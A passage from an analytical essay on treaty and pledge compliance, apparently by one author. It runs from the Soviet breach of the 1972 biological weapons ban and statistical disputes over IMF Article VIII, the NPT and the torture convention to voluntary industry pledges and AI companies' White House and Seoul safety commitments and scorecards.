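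He still had to convince the General Staff, where Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov was the main advocate of biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the generals were receptive because they believed the United States was ahead in several kinds of weapon, and because the Soviet Union had fought China on their border in 1969. They could also easily imagine that the Americans were lying. American intelligence had used double agents since the 1960s to mislead Moscow about chemical and biological work, and after Nixon's announcement the agents passed on a false story that the United States had kept a secret programme. If the story influenced the Soviet decision, the deception backfired badly. But the available Politburo documents don't mention the story, and no known informant had heard of it.

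Some of the best-known evidence on why the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978. He wrote in his memoirs that the defence ministry was happy to sign because, without international controls, nobody would know what it was doing. If he was right, the Soviet government joined for appearances and never meant to comply. This is plausible, and most historians accept something like it. But a defector's memoir is weak evidence of motive under the rule set out at the start, and nobody outside Russia has seen a document from 1971 or 1972 that confirms his account.

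In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. The United States complained repeatedly, but it had no right to visit and couldn't prove its case. Britain and the United States got a detailed account of the programme only when Pasechnik defected in October 1989, and they raised it privately with the Soviet government in 1990. In 1992 Yeltsin admitted the violation and ordered the programme to end. British and American teams visited some of the sites until 1994, when Russia insisted on conditions that ended the visits. Its main military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders. Russian officials now say, falsely, that the programme was purely defensive.

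Members later spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would be unlikely to catch a cheat but might expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories.

### Why the two 1972 agreements turned out differently

In the spring of 1972, the Soviet leadership signed the SALT agreements, which it mostly kept, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which it was already preparing to break. Neither allowed inspectors. Satellites could count the launchers that SALT limited, but they couldn't distinguish a plant that makes anthrax from one that makes vaccines. How easily the weapons could be hidden therefore seems to have mattered more than the agreements' verification terms. Inspectors might have made up for this, but that is uncertain because the equipment for making vaccines and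 weapons also looks similar from inside a plant.

Some evidence suggests that the prospect of inspection changed Soviet behaviour. By 1986 the talks on the chemical convention had made it likely that foreigners would visit Soviet sites. The Politburo set a timetable for destroying the stocks of biological weapons and the machines that filled them, and officials carried it out slowly over the next few years. The government gave up the parts of the programme that a visitor would recognise but kept those that could pass for medicine. Its motives hadn't obviously changed, because it continued advanced research and went on lying about it.

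Detection can't explain everything, because the United States signed the same convention, which had no inspectors, and gave up its weapons. This comparison favours motive as an explanation, or at least the value each government put on the weapons. In the earlier model's terms, American officials thought a breach would gain them almost nothing (G was close to zero), while the Soviet generals expected a great deal from it. Nixon had also stopped the American programme before the treaty existed, so the Soviet Union didn't need to comply to get American restraint (S was small). The convention was therefore shallow for the United States and deep for the Soviet Union, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues.

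But the Soviet Union could also keep a secret more easily than the United States. A large American programme would have needed money from Congress and silence from thousands of employees, journalists and senators, and the CIA couldn't keep even 11 grams hidden for long. The Soviet government faced no such constraints, so with no inspectors in either country, it was much less likely to be caught.

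The Soviet leaders also seem to have decided on the new programme before they signed the convention, so the convention's weakness can't have tempted them into starting it. They may have agreed to the convention because it had no checks, in which case their motive and the lack of verification aren't separate causes of the cheating. Soviet biological weapons work had existed in some form since 1928, with its own institutes and generals, who would have resisted closing it under any treaty.

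Two agreements and two countries are too few to show why compliance differed. SALT limited visible weapons, offered the Soviet Union something it wanted, and held back a rival that would otherwise have kept building. The biological convention did none of these things, and any one of them could explain the difference in compliance. The chemical convention partly tests whether visibility matters, since Libya, Syria and possibly Russia each destroyed what inspectors could count and kept something they couldn't. But this comparison somewhat understates the role of motive, because each government chose what to declare and presumably held back what it valued most.

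## Statistical studies and experiments on why states join treaties

Two weapons bans offer few cases, so political scientists have also compared treaty members with non-members across many countries and years. A simple comparison of the two groups is misleading. A government that accepts Article VIII of the founding agreement of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promises not to restrict payments abroad for everyday purposes such as imports, travel and interest on loans. In von Stein's data, which cover 1967 to 1997, governments that had made this promise restricted payments in about 26 per cent of years, compared with about 76 per cent for governments that hadn't. At least part of this gap of 50 percentage points is a selection effect rather than a result of the promise, because the IMF usually urged a government to sign only after it had lifted most or all of its restrictions.

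### Sincere and strategic ratifiers

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) sorts governments by whether they agree with a treaty and whether they join it. *Sincere ratifiers* value what the treaty requires and expect to comply. *Strategic ratifiers* join because other countries are joining, to avoid criticism, or to please some group at home. They benefit now but risk being held to the treaty later. *False negatives* agree with a treaty but stay out of it. Her main example is the United States, which hasn't ratified the conventions on women's and children's rights, although its own laws protect both groups reasonably well. Ratifying would take a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

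Strategic ratifiers either have what we called a reputation motive or are responding to an inducement. Sincerity differs slightly from the stability motive, because a government can want to end torture everywhere without thinking that torture abroad endangers it. False negatives matter mainly for the statistics, because they improve the average behaviour of non-members, which can hide part of a treaty's effect. In the first section's invented example, 18 companies tested their models without signing the pledge. A real company might do that because it agreed with the pledge but its lawyers objected to the wording.

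Simmons argues that strategic ratification works only while outsiders know little about what a government does, since an obviously insincere promise earns no credit. She finds that governments copy their neighbours' ratifications most in regions where information is scarce and rights practices aren't becoming more alike. If she is right, weak checking makes cheating safer for every member and also attracts members who never intended to comply.

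### The dispute over Article VIII

In *International Law and State Behavior*, Simmons (2000) studied the IMF's Article VIII, partly because signing is voluntary and permanent, and the IMF neither pays governments to sign nor punishes those that don't. Her data covered 133 countries for an average of about 20 years each.

She argued that governments signed for the sake of their reputation. Investors and traders prefer countries that let money out, and breaking a legal promise is more embarrassing than going back on a policy announcement. Governments did tend to follow their competitors. When the share of signatories in a region rose by ten percentage points, the rate at which the remaining countries signed rose by 31 per cent. Countries that were borrowing from the IMF signed at a rate about 44 per cent lower than others, which is hard to explain if the IMF was using loans to buy signatures.

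She then estimated the treaty effect by comparing signatories with non-signatories in similar economic conditions. One year after lifting its restrictions, a non-signatory had an 87 per cent chance of reimposing them, compared with 69 per cent for a signatory. The gap was widest about two years after restrictions were lifted and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons took this to mean that the promise mattered most while a government was trying to win back lost trust.

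von Stein reanalysed the same data and noticed that future signatories changed their behaviour before they signed. About four years ahead, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. Once she allowed for economic conditions, countries in those last four years behaved much like countries that had already signed. She suspected a cause that wasn't in the data, such as a new government that believed in open markets and would have lifted the restrictions anyway.

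To allow for such causes, she estimated three linked equations for whether a country signs, whether a signatory restricts payments, and whether a non-signatory does. The method lets unmeasured influences on signing also affect restrictions. For signatories the correlation was −0.53, meaning that unmeasured factors that made a country more likely to sign also tended to make it less likely to restrict payments. She then calculated how an average non-signatory would have behaved if it had signed. Most of the treaty effect disappeared after the first year. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly by screening out governments that wouldn't comply, because preparing to sign is hard enough to deter them.

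In their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins argued that the treaty also constrains its members. If a government lifts restrictions early because it plans to sign and wants to avoid embarrassment afterwards, then the treaty caused some of the improvement before signing.

Simmons and Hopkins also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. It included a variable that marked every year after a country had signed. Only signatories have such years, so the variable predicted signing perfectly, which left the method with no correct estimate to find. They also objected that she had changed several things at once. Countries become less likely to bring back restrictions the longer they go without them, and von Stein had allowed for this differently from Simmons. When Simmons and Hopkins put von Stein's treatment of time into Simmons's original model, without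 correcting for selection, they got nearly the same result as von Stein. Removing the selection correction from her model changed the estimate by only about four points.

Finally, they tried *matching*, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looks the same on everything measured. They could observe 66 countries from four years before signing to one year after, and had 1,634 comparable periods in which a country didn't sign. They matched on past restrictions and the estimated chance of signing, and used open capital markets, membership of the world trade system and democracy as rough signs of political will.

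| Analysis | Method | Estimated fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Regression on measured conditions | 27 points at its peak |
| von Stein | Three linked equations | 13 points in the first year, then almost nothing |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Simmons's regression with von Stein's treatment of time | 12 points |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Matching | 24 points in the year after signing (95 per cent interval 4 to 43) |

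The last estimate is close to the first, but its range is very wide, and matching can't correct for differences that nobody measured. It also describes an unusual group, since only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories had a good match. In one of the matched samples, the signatories had restricted payments about 70 per cent of the time over the previous four years, with little improvement before they signed. For these countries the promise was deep, in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. Article VIII could therefore have screened the countries that had already reformed and constrained some of those that hadn't, which would make both sides partly right.

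None of this tests what signatories do in secret, because the IMF publishes data on each country's restrictions and importers who can't get dollars notice immediately. The theory discussed earlier predicts that motives matter most where breaches are hard to see, and Article VIII offers very little evidence on that prediction.

### How well the corrections work

In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (2016), Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks tested the usual corrections with a placebo. They reran the 94 analyses in 16 published studies of subjects that have little or nothing to do with trade, such as torture, literacy and whether a country has a legislature. To each analysis they added a variable for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor. At the threshold they used, about 10 per cent of the analyses should have shown an effect of membership by chance,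 but 34 per cent did.

Because the WTO might affect literacy indirectly, the researchers repeated the test with a treaty that licenses trade in endangered plants and animals. Joining that treaty appeared to have an effect in 27 per cent of the analyses. Taken literally, one result meant that joining cut the probability of political instability by 43 per cent.

The standard corrections had limited success. Comparing each country only with itself over time lowered the WTO figure to 29 per cent but raised the figure for the endangered species treaty to 36 per cent. Matching gave 31 per cent for the WTO, removing 14 of the false results but creating 12 new ones. Countries differ in many unmeasured ways at once, and correcting for one difference can worsen the distortion from another.

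The percentages are somewhat uncertain, since 94 analyses from 16 studies aren't 94 independent tests, and nine of the studies produced no false WTO result in their original form. But the finding is a problem for everyone in the Article VIII dispute, including Simmons and Hopkins, who relied on matching. Chaudoin and colleagues recommend asking how strong the unmeasured reasons for joining would have to be, compared with the measured ones, to explain a result away. If even weak unmeasured reasons could do so, the result deserves little trust.

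### The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty

The closest arms control counterpart is the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and accept international inspectors. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that more than 190 countries have signed, that only North Korea withdrew in the first 50 years, and that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while under the treaty and its inspections.

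Selection could explain much of why that record looks excellent. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined, presumably because they wanted to be free to build them. Sweden, which had worked on nuclear weapons after the Second World War, had largely given up the idea by the time it signed in 1968.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated each country's general willingness to make treaty commitments from the other treaties it had joined, and used the estimate to account for some countries always being likelier to join the NPT. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One reason Fuhrmann and Lupu give is that the treaty reduces uncertainty about what other countries are doing. In the earlier model, this raises q, a party's confidence that its rival is complying, which a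 stability signatory needs.

Their correction is clever, but it measures a country's attitude to treaties, not whether it wants nuclear weapons. A government can join nearly every treaty and still want them, as Iraq and Libya did while they were members of the NPT. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* cites Fuhrmann and Lupu's own summary of 13 quantitative studies, which had mixed results, and questions whether statistics can settle the matter. Nearly every country has joined the NPT and very few have ever tried to build a bomb, so there are few cases to compare.

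### Why torturers join the Convention Against Torture

With Article VIII and the NPT, the worry is that the states that join already behave well, but many states that practise torture have joined the UN Convention Against Torture. *The Cost of Commitment* (Hathaway, 2003) reports that about 40 per cent of the countries with the most recorded torture had ratified it, roughly the same share as among countries with no recorded torture. Hathaway argues that governments consider both how burdensome compliance would be and how likely anyone is to make them comply, so where enforcement is weak, a government that practises torture can join without much expectation of having to stop.

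That explains why a government that tortures has little to lose by joining, but not what it gains. Many scholars assumed that other countries rewarded ratification with aid, trade or approval. Nielsen and Simmons tested this in *Rewards for Ratification* (2015). They studied the torture convention, the main treaty on civil and political rights, and an optional addition to each that lets individuals complain to an international committee. They matched countries that ratified with similar countries that didn't, accounted for actual human rights practices, and followed both groups for six years.

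Ratifiers got no detectable increase in aid. Only 16 of 448 alternative versions of that test gave any evidence of a reward. For two of the four agreements, ratification raised the chance of a new trade agreement by about 2.5 percentage points, but trade itself didn't increase. In most of the tests, ratification didn't make investment treaties more likely, and in two cases it made them less likely. Officials in Norway and Germany, two generous donors that have ratified most human rights treaties, said they didn't tie aid to ratification.

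Praise was almost as scarce. Nielsen and Simmons searched 34,335 European Union press releases and found 16 that praised a country for joining or carrying out a human rights treaty. The US State Department's daily briefings contained no praise for ratification. Although they weren't looking for criticism, Nielsen and Simmons also came across 31 EU releases that accused countries of violating treaties they had joined. A government that ratifies to win praise may therefore mostly be giving its critics a commitment to cite against it.

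Nielsen and Simmons acknowledge that they can't observe what leaders privately expected. They reasonably argue that leaders would have stopped expecting rewards that never came, though a leader who joins only one treaty has little chance to learn this. The study's averages could also hide a few cases in which states did join in exchange for rewards. The result may not extend to weapons treaties. Western governments had little reason to reward a signature on a human rights treaty, but other governments badly wanted Libya's and Syria's chemical weapons destroyed, and the inducements were explicit.

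Dictatorships may also join for domestic reasons rather than for rewards from abroad. Vreeland (2008), in *Political Institutions and Human Rights*, found that dictatorships that practise torture are more likely than others to join the UN Convention Against Torture. He thinks both the torture and the joining follow from how a dictator shares power. Where there is one party or none, few people dare to oppose the regime, so it has fewer people to torture and no one it must make concessions to. Where a dictator tolerates several parties, more people go beyond the opposition he permits and are imprisoned and tortured. But the parties also have some influence, and signing the convention is an easy concession to make to them. On this account, signatories torture more than other dictatorships even if the convention has no effect on them.

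Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) start from the same pattern in *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think a dictator signs so that others will see him break his word. The convention requires members to prosecute or extradite torturers they find on their territory, so a dictator who signs and goes on torturing has more to fear if he ever loses power. By taking that risk, he shows his opponents that he intends to keep power by any means. The risk is small but real. Augusto Pinochet's government ratified the convention in 1988, and in 1999 British judges relied on it when they ruled that he could face extradition for torture.

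This is a costly signal of the kind described earlier, but it signals an intention to violate. Hollyer and Rosendorff also predicted that dictatorships that signed would last longer and face less opposition, and found that they did. But a successful concession could have the same results, since an opposition that has won something may also quieten down. A later study, *Divergent Incentives for Dictators*, supports the idea that opposition parties encourage dictators to join the convention. It adds that effective courts discourage them from joining, because judges might enforce it.

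Making a concession to the opposition and threatening it are very different motives, but both fit the same facts about who joins, because these studies infer the motive from traits such as the number of legal parties. O'Mahoney found the same problem in research on the International Criminal Court. A record of what the dictator told his ministers before he signed might solve it, but more countries or better corrections for selection wouldn't.

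### An experiment on policymakers

In an experiment, researchers can change a reason for joining and see whether the decision changes too. For *No False Promises* (2017), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor recruited 95 Americans who had made or influenced trade policy, including former members of Congress, senior officials, negotiators and business executives. The participants had an average of 22 years of relevant experience.

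Each person read about an imaginary trade agreement. For a random half, the agreement had an independent body that promptly punished violators, and for the rest it had no formal punishment. The participants said how likely they would be to sign. They then learned that their own country had a 50 per cent chance of being unable to meet its obligations, and answered again.

After the warning, the number of the 95 who put their chance of signing above 60 per cent fell from 61 to 36, and the average chance fell by about 15 percentage points. Enforcement mattered surprisingly little. It added only about three points to the drop in the average, a difference small enough to be chance. People disliked making a promise they might not keep, even when nobody would formally punish them for breaking it.

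Hafner-Burton and colleagues suspected that participants were thinking about reputation and later retaliation, which take years to take full effect. If so, patient people should be more cautious. To measure patience, they offered each participant twenty choices between $100 within 30 days and a somewhat larger sum within 60. After the warning, willingness to sign fell by about 11 points more among the most patient participants than among the least patient. Nobody can assign patience at random, so this result is only a correlation, and patient people may differ in other ways. It still suggests that two officials with the same motive could treat the same promise differently because one cares more about the distant future.

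The main result also needs some caution, because everyone who heard about the risk of default also heard that default could damage the country's credibility, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the risk from that of the reminder. The sample was small, American and concerned with trade, where governments are used to holding each other to their commitments. More than a third of the participants still thought they would probably sign.

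The warning was also about a country that might be *unable* to comply, such as one whose government signs in good faith but worries about the next election or financial crisis. The experiment didn't ask anyone to consider signing a treaty while preparing to break it, as the Soviet government did with the ban on biological weapons in 1972.

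## How companies performed after signing voluntary pledges

Most AI agreements signed so far are company pledges with no penalties. Companies in other industries have made such pledges since the 1980s, and some of these pledges are old enough that researchers have compared what signers and non-signers did afterwards.

### The chemical industry

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans who viewed chemical companies favourably fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Polls found that people who lived far from a chemical plant barely distinguished one company from another, so accidents at careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade group that later lobbied for the Chemical Weapons Convention, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme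 that all its members had to adopt.

Responsible Care listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. For example, members had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided how much and how. A company could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short in the program's first decade.

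In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of these companies belonged to the programme. American factories must report their releases of certain toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

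Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved no faster. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by about 2. Members also improved more slowly relative to similar plants, but that gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, though more confident that it didn't make them better. The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half in these years, so many members could have reported large reductions even if the programme had no effect.

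King and Lenox infer that companies joined to protect a shared reputation. Those that joined were mostly large companies, companies that made little besides chemicals, and companies whose names or brands a sample of business students recognised. This evidence doesn't depend on how the companies behaved after joining, so it avoids the circular reasoning described in the first section. But large, well-known polluters also have the most to fear from new laws, and the study can't separate the two motives.

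The shared reputation may explain why the motive had so little effect. When the public can't tell companies apart, most of the damage from a breach falls on the other companies. This makes R, the reputational damage to the company itself in the earlier model, small even for a company that joined for its reputation.

American nuclear operators had the same problem after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and their safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, seems to have done much better. King and Lenox point out that it had the backing of a government regulator. The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the regulator, which then inspected the plant and in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so enforcement may not fully explain the better results. King later argued, in Tuck School of Business' *The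 Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checkers. According to a federal report he cites, his research with Lenox helped to improve Responsible Care.

### Electric utilities and investment funds

In 1993 the Clinton administration promised to bring American greenhouse gas emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, and electric utilities worried about new rules. Their trade associations and the Department of Energy set up the Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme in which each utility chose its own target and reported on its progress. A utility could leave at any time and faced no penalty for missing its target.

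*Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) studied 132 large utilities, of which 62 signed a voluntary agreement at an official ceremony in March 1995, 21 signed later, and 49 never signed. It estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, then compared their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000. Participants as a whole did no better than non-participants. The early joiners did significantly better, but the late joiners didn't.

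The direction of the early joiners' result is more trustworthy than its estimated size, which is hard to believe. Delmas and Montes-Sancho calculate that a utility with average emissions of 0.69 tons per megawatt-hour in 1996 would have reached 0.204 tons in 2000 if it had joined early. They call this a decrease of 14.1 per cent, against 1.6 per cent for all participants, but a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 is about 70 per cent. The smaller percentages seem to be yearly averages. Few utilities could cut their emissions by 70 per cent in four years without replacing most of their power stations. The estimate may also include differences that existed before the programme, because the researchers' equation compares utilities' emission levels, not how much each utility's emissions changed after it joined.

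Delmas and Montes-Sancho infer that the early joiners wanted to head off regulation. These utilities tended to operate in states whose members of Congress voted for environmental laws, and they spent more on dealings with regulators. The president of the industry's main trade association said that utilities would continue their voluntary programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". Early joiners had also spent more on air pollution controls before the programme began, and the Department of Energy had suggested that they might later get credit for their emission cuts. Some of their good performance therefore looks like a selection effect.

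The late joiners had spent less on pollution controls than the utilities that stayed out. By the time they signed, staying out could be embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on its list of the worst polluters, partly because it hadn't joined. If the late joiners signed to avoid that kind of attention, then real effort in this programme was associated with the threat of regulation, which is close to what we called an inducement, and not with the fear of embarrassment. But the early joiners were also more prominent, so more people were watching them.

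A third programme, the Principles for Responsible Investment, was launched in 2006 with United Nations support. It commits investors to consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues when they choose and manage their holdings. Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, studied American mutual funds whose managers pick their own shares. In the six quarters after signing, the funds' inflows rose by 4.9 per cent a quarter. But the ESG scores of the shares they held did not improve, whichever of three rating firms supplied the scores, and a comparison with similar funds that hadn't signed gave the same result. The signatories also voted more often for management's proposals on social issues.

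Kim and Yoon conclude that most signatories used the label to attract capital. Their evidence of motive is weaker than that in the other two studies because much of it comes from what happened after the funds signed. A fund that signed in good faith and then found that none of its staff could analyse ESG issues would have left much the same record. Kim and Yoon also acknowledge that they can't see private conversations between funds and companies.

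*Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) provides somewhat better evidence on motive because it compares investors around the world. Outside the United States, signatories held shares with better ESG scores than non-signatories did. American signatories' shares scored no better. Gibson Brandon and colleagues suspect that American signatories are more commercially driven, and cite a survey in which ethical reasons mattered more to European investors. However, the rules on responsible investing also differ between regions.

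The worst American signatories reported no ESG work, and their holdings scored lower than those of non-signatories. They tended to have performed badly before, to serve individual savers and to have joined recently. Such firms need new money, and their customers probably won't check whether they follow the principles. Among American signatories, those that did the least attracted the most money. Bauer, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic. They find that investors who report better practices do hold more sustainable shares, and that clients give more money to investors whose annual reports get better grades from the organisation behind the principles. Wanting a good reputation may therefore lead signatories to behave better when someone else grades them.

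### The White House commitments on AI

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to *red-team* their models, which means having people attack them to find weaknesses, and to share information about risks. They also promised to protect their *model weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Other commitments covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws, watermarks on AI-generated images and sound, public reports on each model, research on risks to society, and the use of AI on major social problems. The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept these commitments.

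*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight commitments. A company generally earned a point only if it had published evidence of what it was doing by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53.3 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 per cent and Apple lowest at 13.3 per cent.

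The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of advanced AI, averaged 74.4 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 per cent. The two comparisons are almost the same, because the six members are all the July signers except Inflection, which scored 36.7 per cent. Inflection's score was probably lower because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024.

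These scores don't measure the effect of the commitments, because Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before signing and had no comparison group of companies that never signed. OpenAI, for instance, gets credit for a *bug bounty* (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that it launched three months before making the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report six months after signing on what they have done, partly to show whether the pledge changed anything.

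### Why the July signers scored higher

The companies that signed in July did better, as early joiners of the Climate Challenge did. Several more mundane explanations need to be ruled out before concluding that the July signers were more sincere. Wang and colleagues publish every company's score on every indicator, so some of these explanations can be tested by leaving indicators out. The table shows the results for the July and September signers.

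| Indicators counted | Signed July 2023 (7 companies) | Signed September 2023 (8 companies) |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Without the two that Forum membership satisfies | 67.9% | 46.0% |
| Without watermarking and model-weight security | 67.7% | 39.7% |
| Bug bounties only (two indicators) | 71.4% | 6.3% |

Differences in how long companies had to publish evidence explain little of the gap between the July and September signers. The September signers had more than 15 months before scoring ended, only about two months less than the July signers. Apple, which had five months, is in neither group.

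Some commitments did not apply to every company. Model-weight security, for example, is irrelevant to a company that doesn't develop its own models. Anthropic's models produced no images or sound, so it got full marks for watermarking by default, as did several September signers. These default marks inflated the September signers' scores. Without the two commitments, the gap widens from 24 points to 28.

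Members of the Frontier Model Forum earn points just for belonging, because the Forum exists partly to share information about risks. But removing the two affected indicators narrows the gap by only about two points. The Forum may have helped its members in other ways, such as by publishing technical reports on how to carry out safety commitments. It may also have attracted companies that were already doing this work.

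Company size explains the scores poorly. Anthropic came second with 80.0 per cent, though it was much smaller than Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce and Adobe, none of which scored above 54 per cent.

The companies' business models explain the gap better. Most of the July signers built and sold the most capable general-purpose models available. The September signers included a chip maker, a company that prepares training data and several sellers of business software. The commitments included red-teaming and reporting on each new model, which OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing. The pledge was probably shallower, in the sense Downs and colleagues use for treaties, for the companies that signed first. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the commitments better matched what the July signers already did.

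Motive could also have contributed. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the companies with the most advanced models had the most to lose from strict rules. But those companies also had more reason to fear what their own models might do, and they got far more attention from journalists and politicians. Companies' reasons for signing are correlated with these other differences between them, and 16 companies are too few to separate the effects.

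### What a score based on public evidence misses

Wang and colleagues give two average scores for model-weight security, 17 per cent in the paper's summary and 22.9 per cent in its main text. The difference seems to come from how they score Palantir, a data-analysis company. As far as the researchers know, Palantir doesn't develop frontier models, so it gets full marks by default in their detailed scores. This produces the higher average. Counting Palantir as zero produces the lower one, and leaving it out gives about 18 per cent. On any of these figures, companies did worse on model-weight security than on any other commitment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points out of three each, and only Anthropic had mentioned a programme to catch insiders who might steal the weights.

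In theory, a party that signs for reputation will neglect whatever its audience can't see. The low security scores are consistent with that, but also with excellent security that nobody has described publicly. Publishing details of a company's defences helps attackers, so silence can be the responsible choice. Wang and colleagues say clearly that a zero means only that they didn't find enough public evidence.

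Scores like these tend to overstate how well reputation-seekers comply, because they depend on what companies disclose. A company that spent $10 million on guarding its weights but said nothing about it would get no points for security, while one that described a modest access system in a blog post would get one or two. A company that cares mainly about its reputation has a strong reason to write that post, whereas one that signed because it feared theft might never think of it. The scores also don't show whether a company ignores a good policy it has published, because the researchers used nothing from journalists, leaks or outside tests.

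Silence about bug bounties is easier to interpret, because a bounty can't work if outsiders don't know about it. Seven of the eight September signers got no points for bug bounties, while every July signer got at least one. The September signers did less on at least this commitment, so the gap between the two groups probably isn't just a difference in how much they publish.

The companies also committed to publishing reports on each model. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations of the kind the commitment called for. A company could put both in the same document, so visibility can't explain the difference. Customers want to know what a model can do, whereas a safety evaluation may frighten them. The companies seem to have kept the parts of the promise that also help sell the product, although some of the 16 may have had no model dangerous enough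 to need such tests.

The loose wording of the commitments helped companies claim they had complied. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by releasing material about its models' abilities and limits, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public releases. Salesforce cited a bug bounty that didn't clearly cover its AI systems. The loose wording also forced the researchers to score generously. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

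An earlier inquiry offers a check that didn't depend only on published documents. In 2024 Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven companies that signed in July 2023 what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less on sharing information and on reporting of flaws by outsiders. Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with hers. But the companies chose what to tell her, so any failures they wanted to hide would be missing from both sets of results.

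### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Nine had already made commitments to the White House. The newcomers included xAI, Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later.

The Seoul text was more specific than the White House one and had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company had to define what level of risk it would consider intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that level. It also promised not to develop or release any model it couldn't keep below that level.

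METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks these frameworks, counted twelve companies that had published one by 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks during 2025. METR's list included ten of the original 16 signers: all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, plus Cohere, G42, Naver and xAI. The six missing signers were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and finished it after six months instead of within the three it had promised.

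In December 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. Most of the frameworks set no numerical limit on the risk a company would accept, and most didn't say which model abilities would make the company pause development.

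Outsiders can see whether a framework exists and how good it is, but rarely whether a company tested a model honestly, found that it was too dangerous and released it anyway. A company can also avoid a breach by revising its own thresholds. The Seoul commitments therefore have the same weakness as the White House ones, because the promise that is easiest to check also takes the least effort to keep. Newer frameworks will be weak evidence of the pledge's own effect, because California has required large developers of frontier models to publish one since January 2026, and signers of the EU's code of practice commit to something similar.

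### Company safety scorecards

Other assessments grade companies on their general safety practices, regardless of what they have signed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. The grades are on the American scale, where an A is worth about 4 points.

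| Company | Grade | Signed in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | Yes, as Google |
| xAI | D (1.17) | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.12) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.10) | Yes |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | No |
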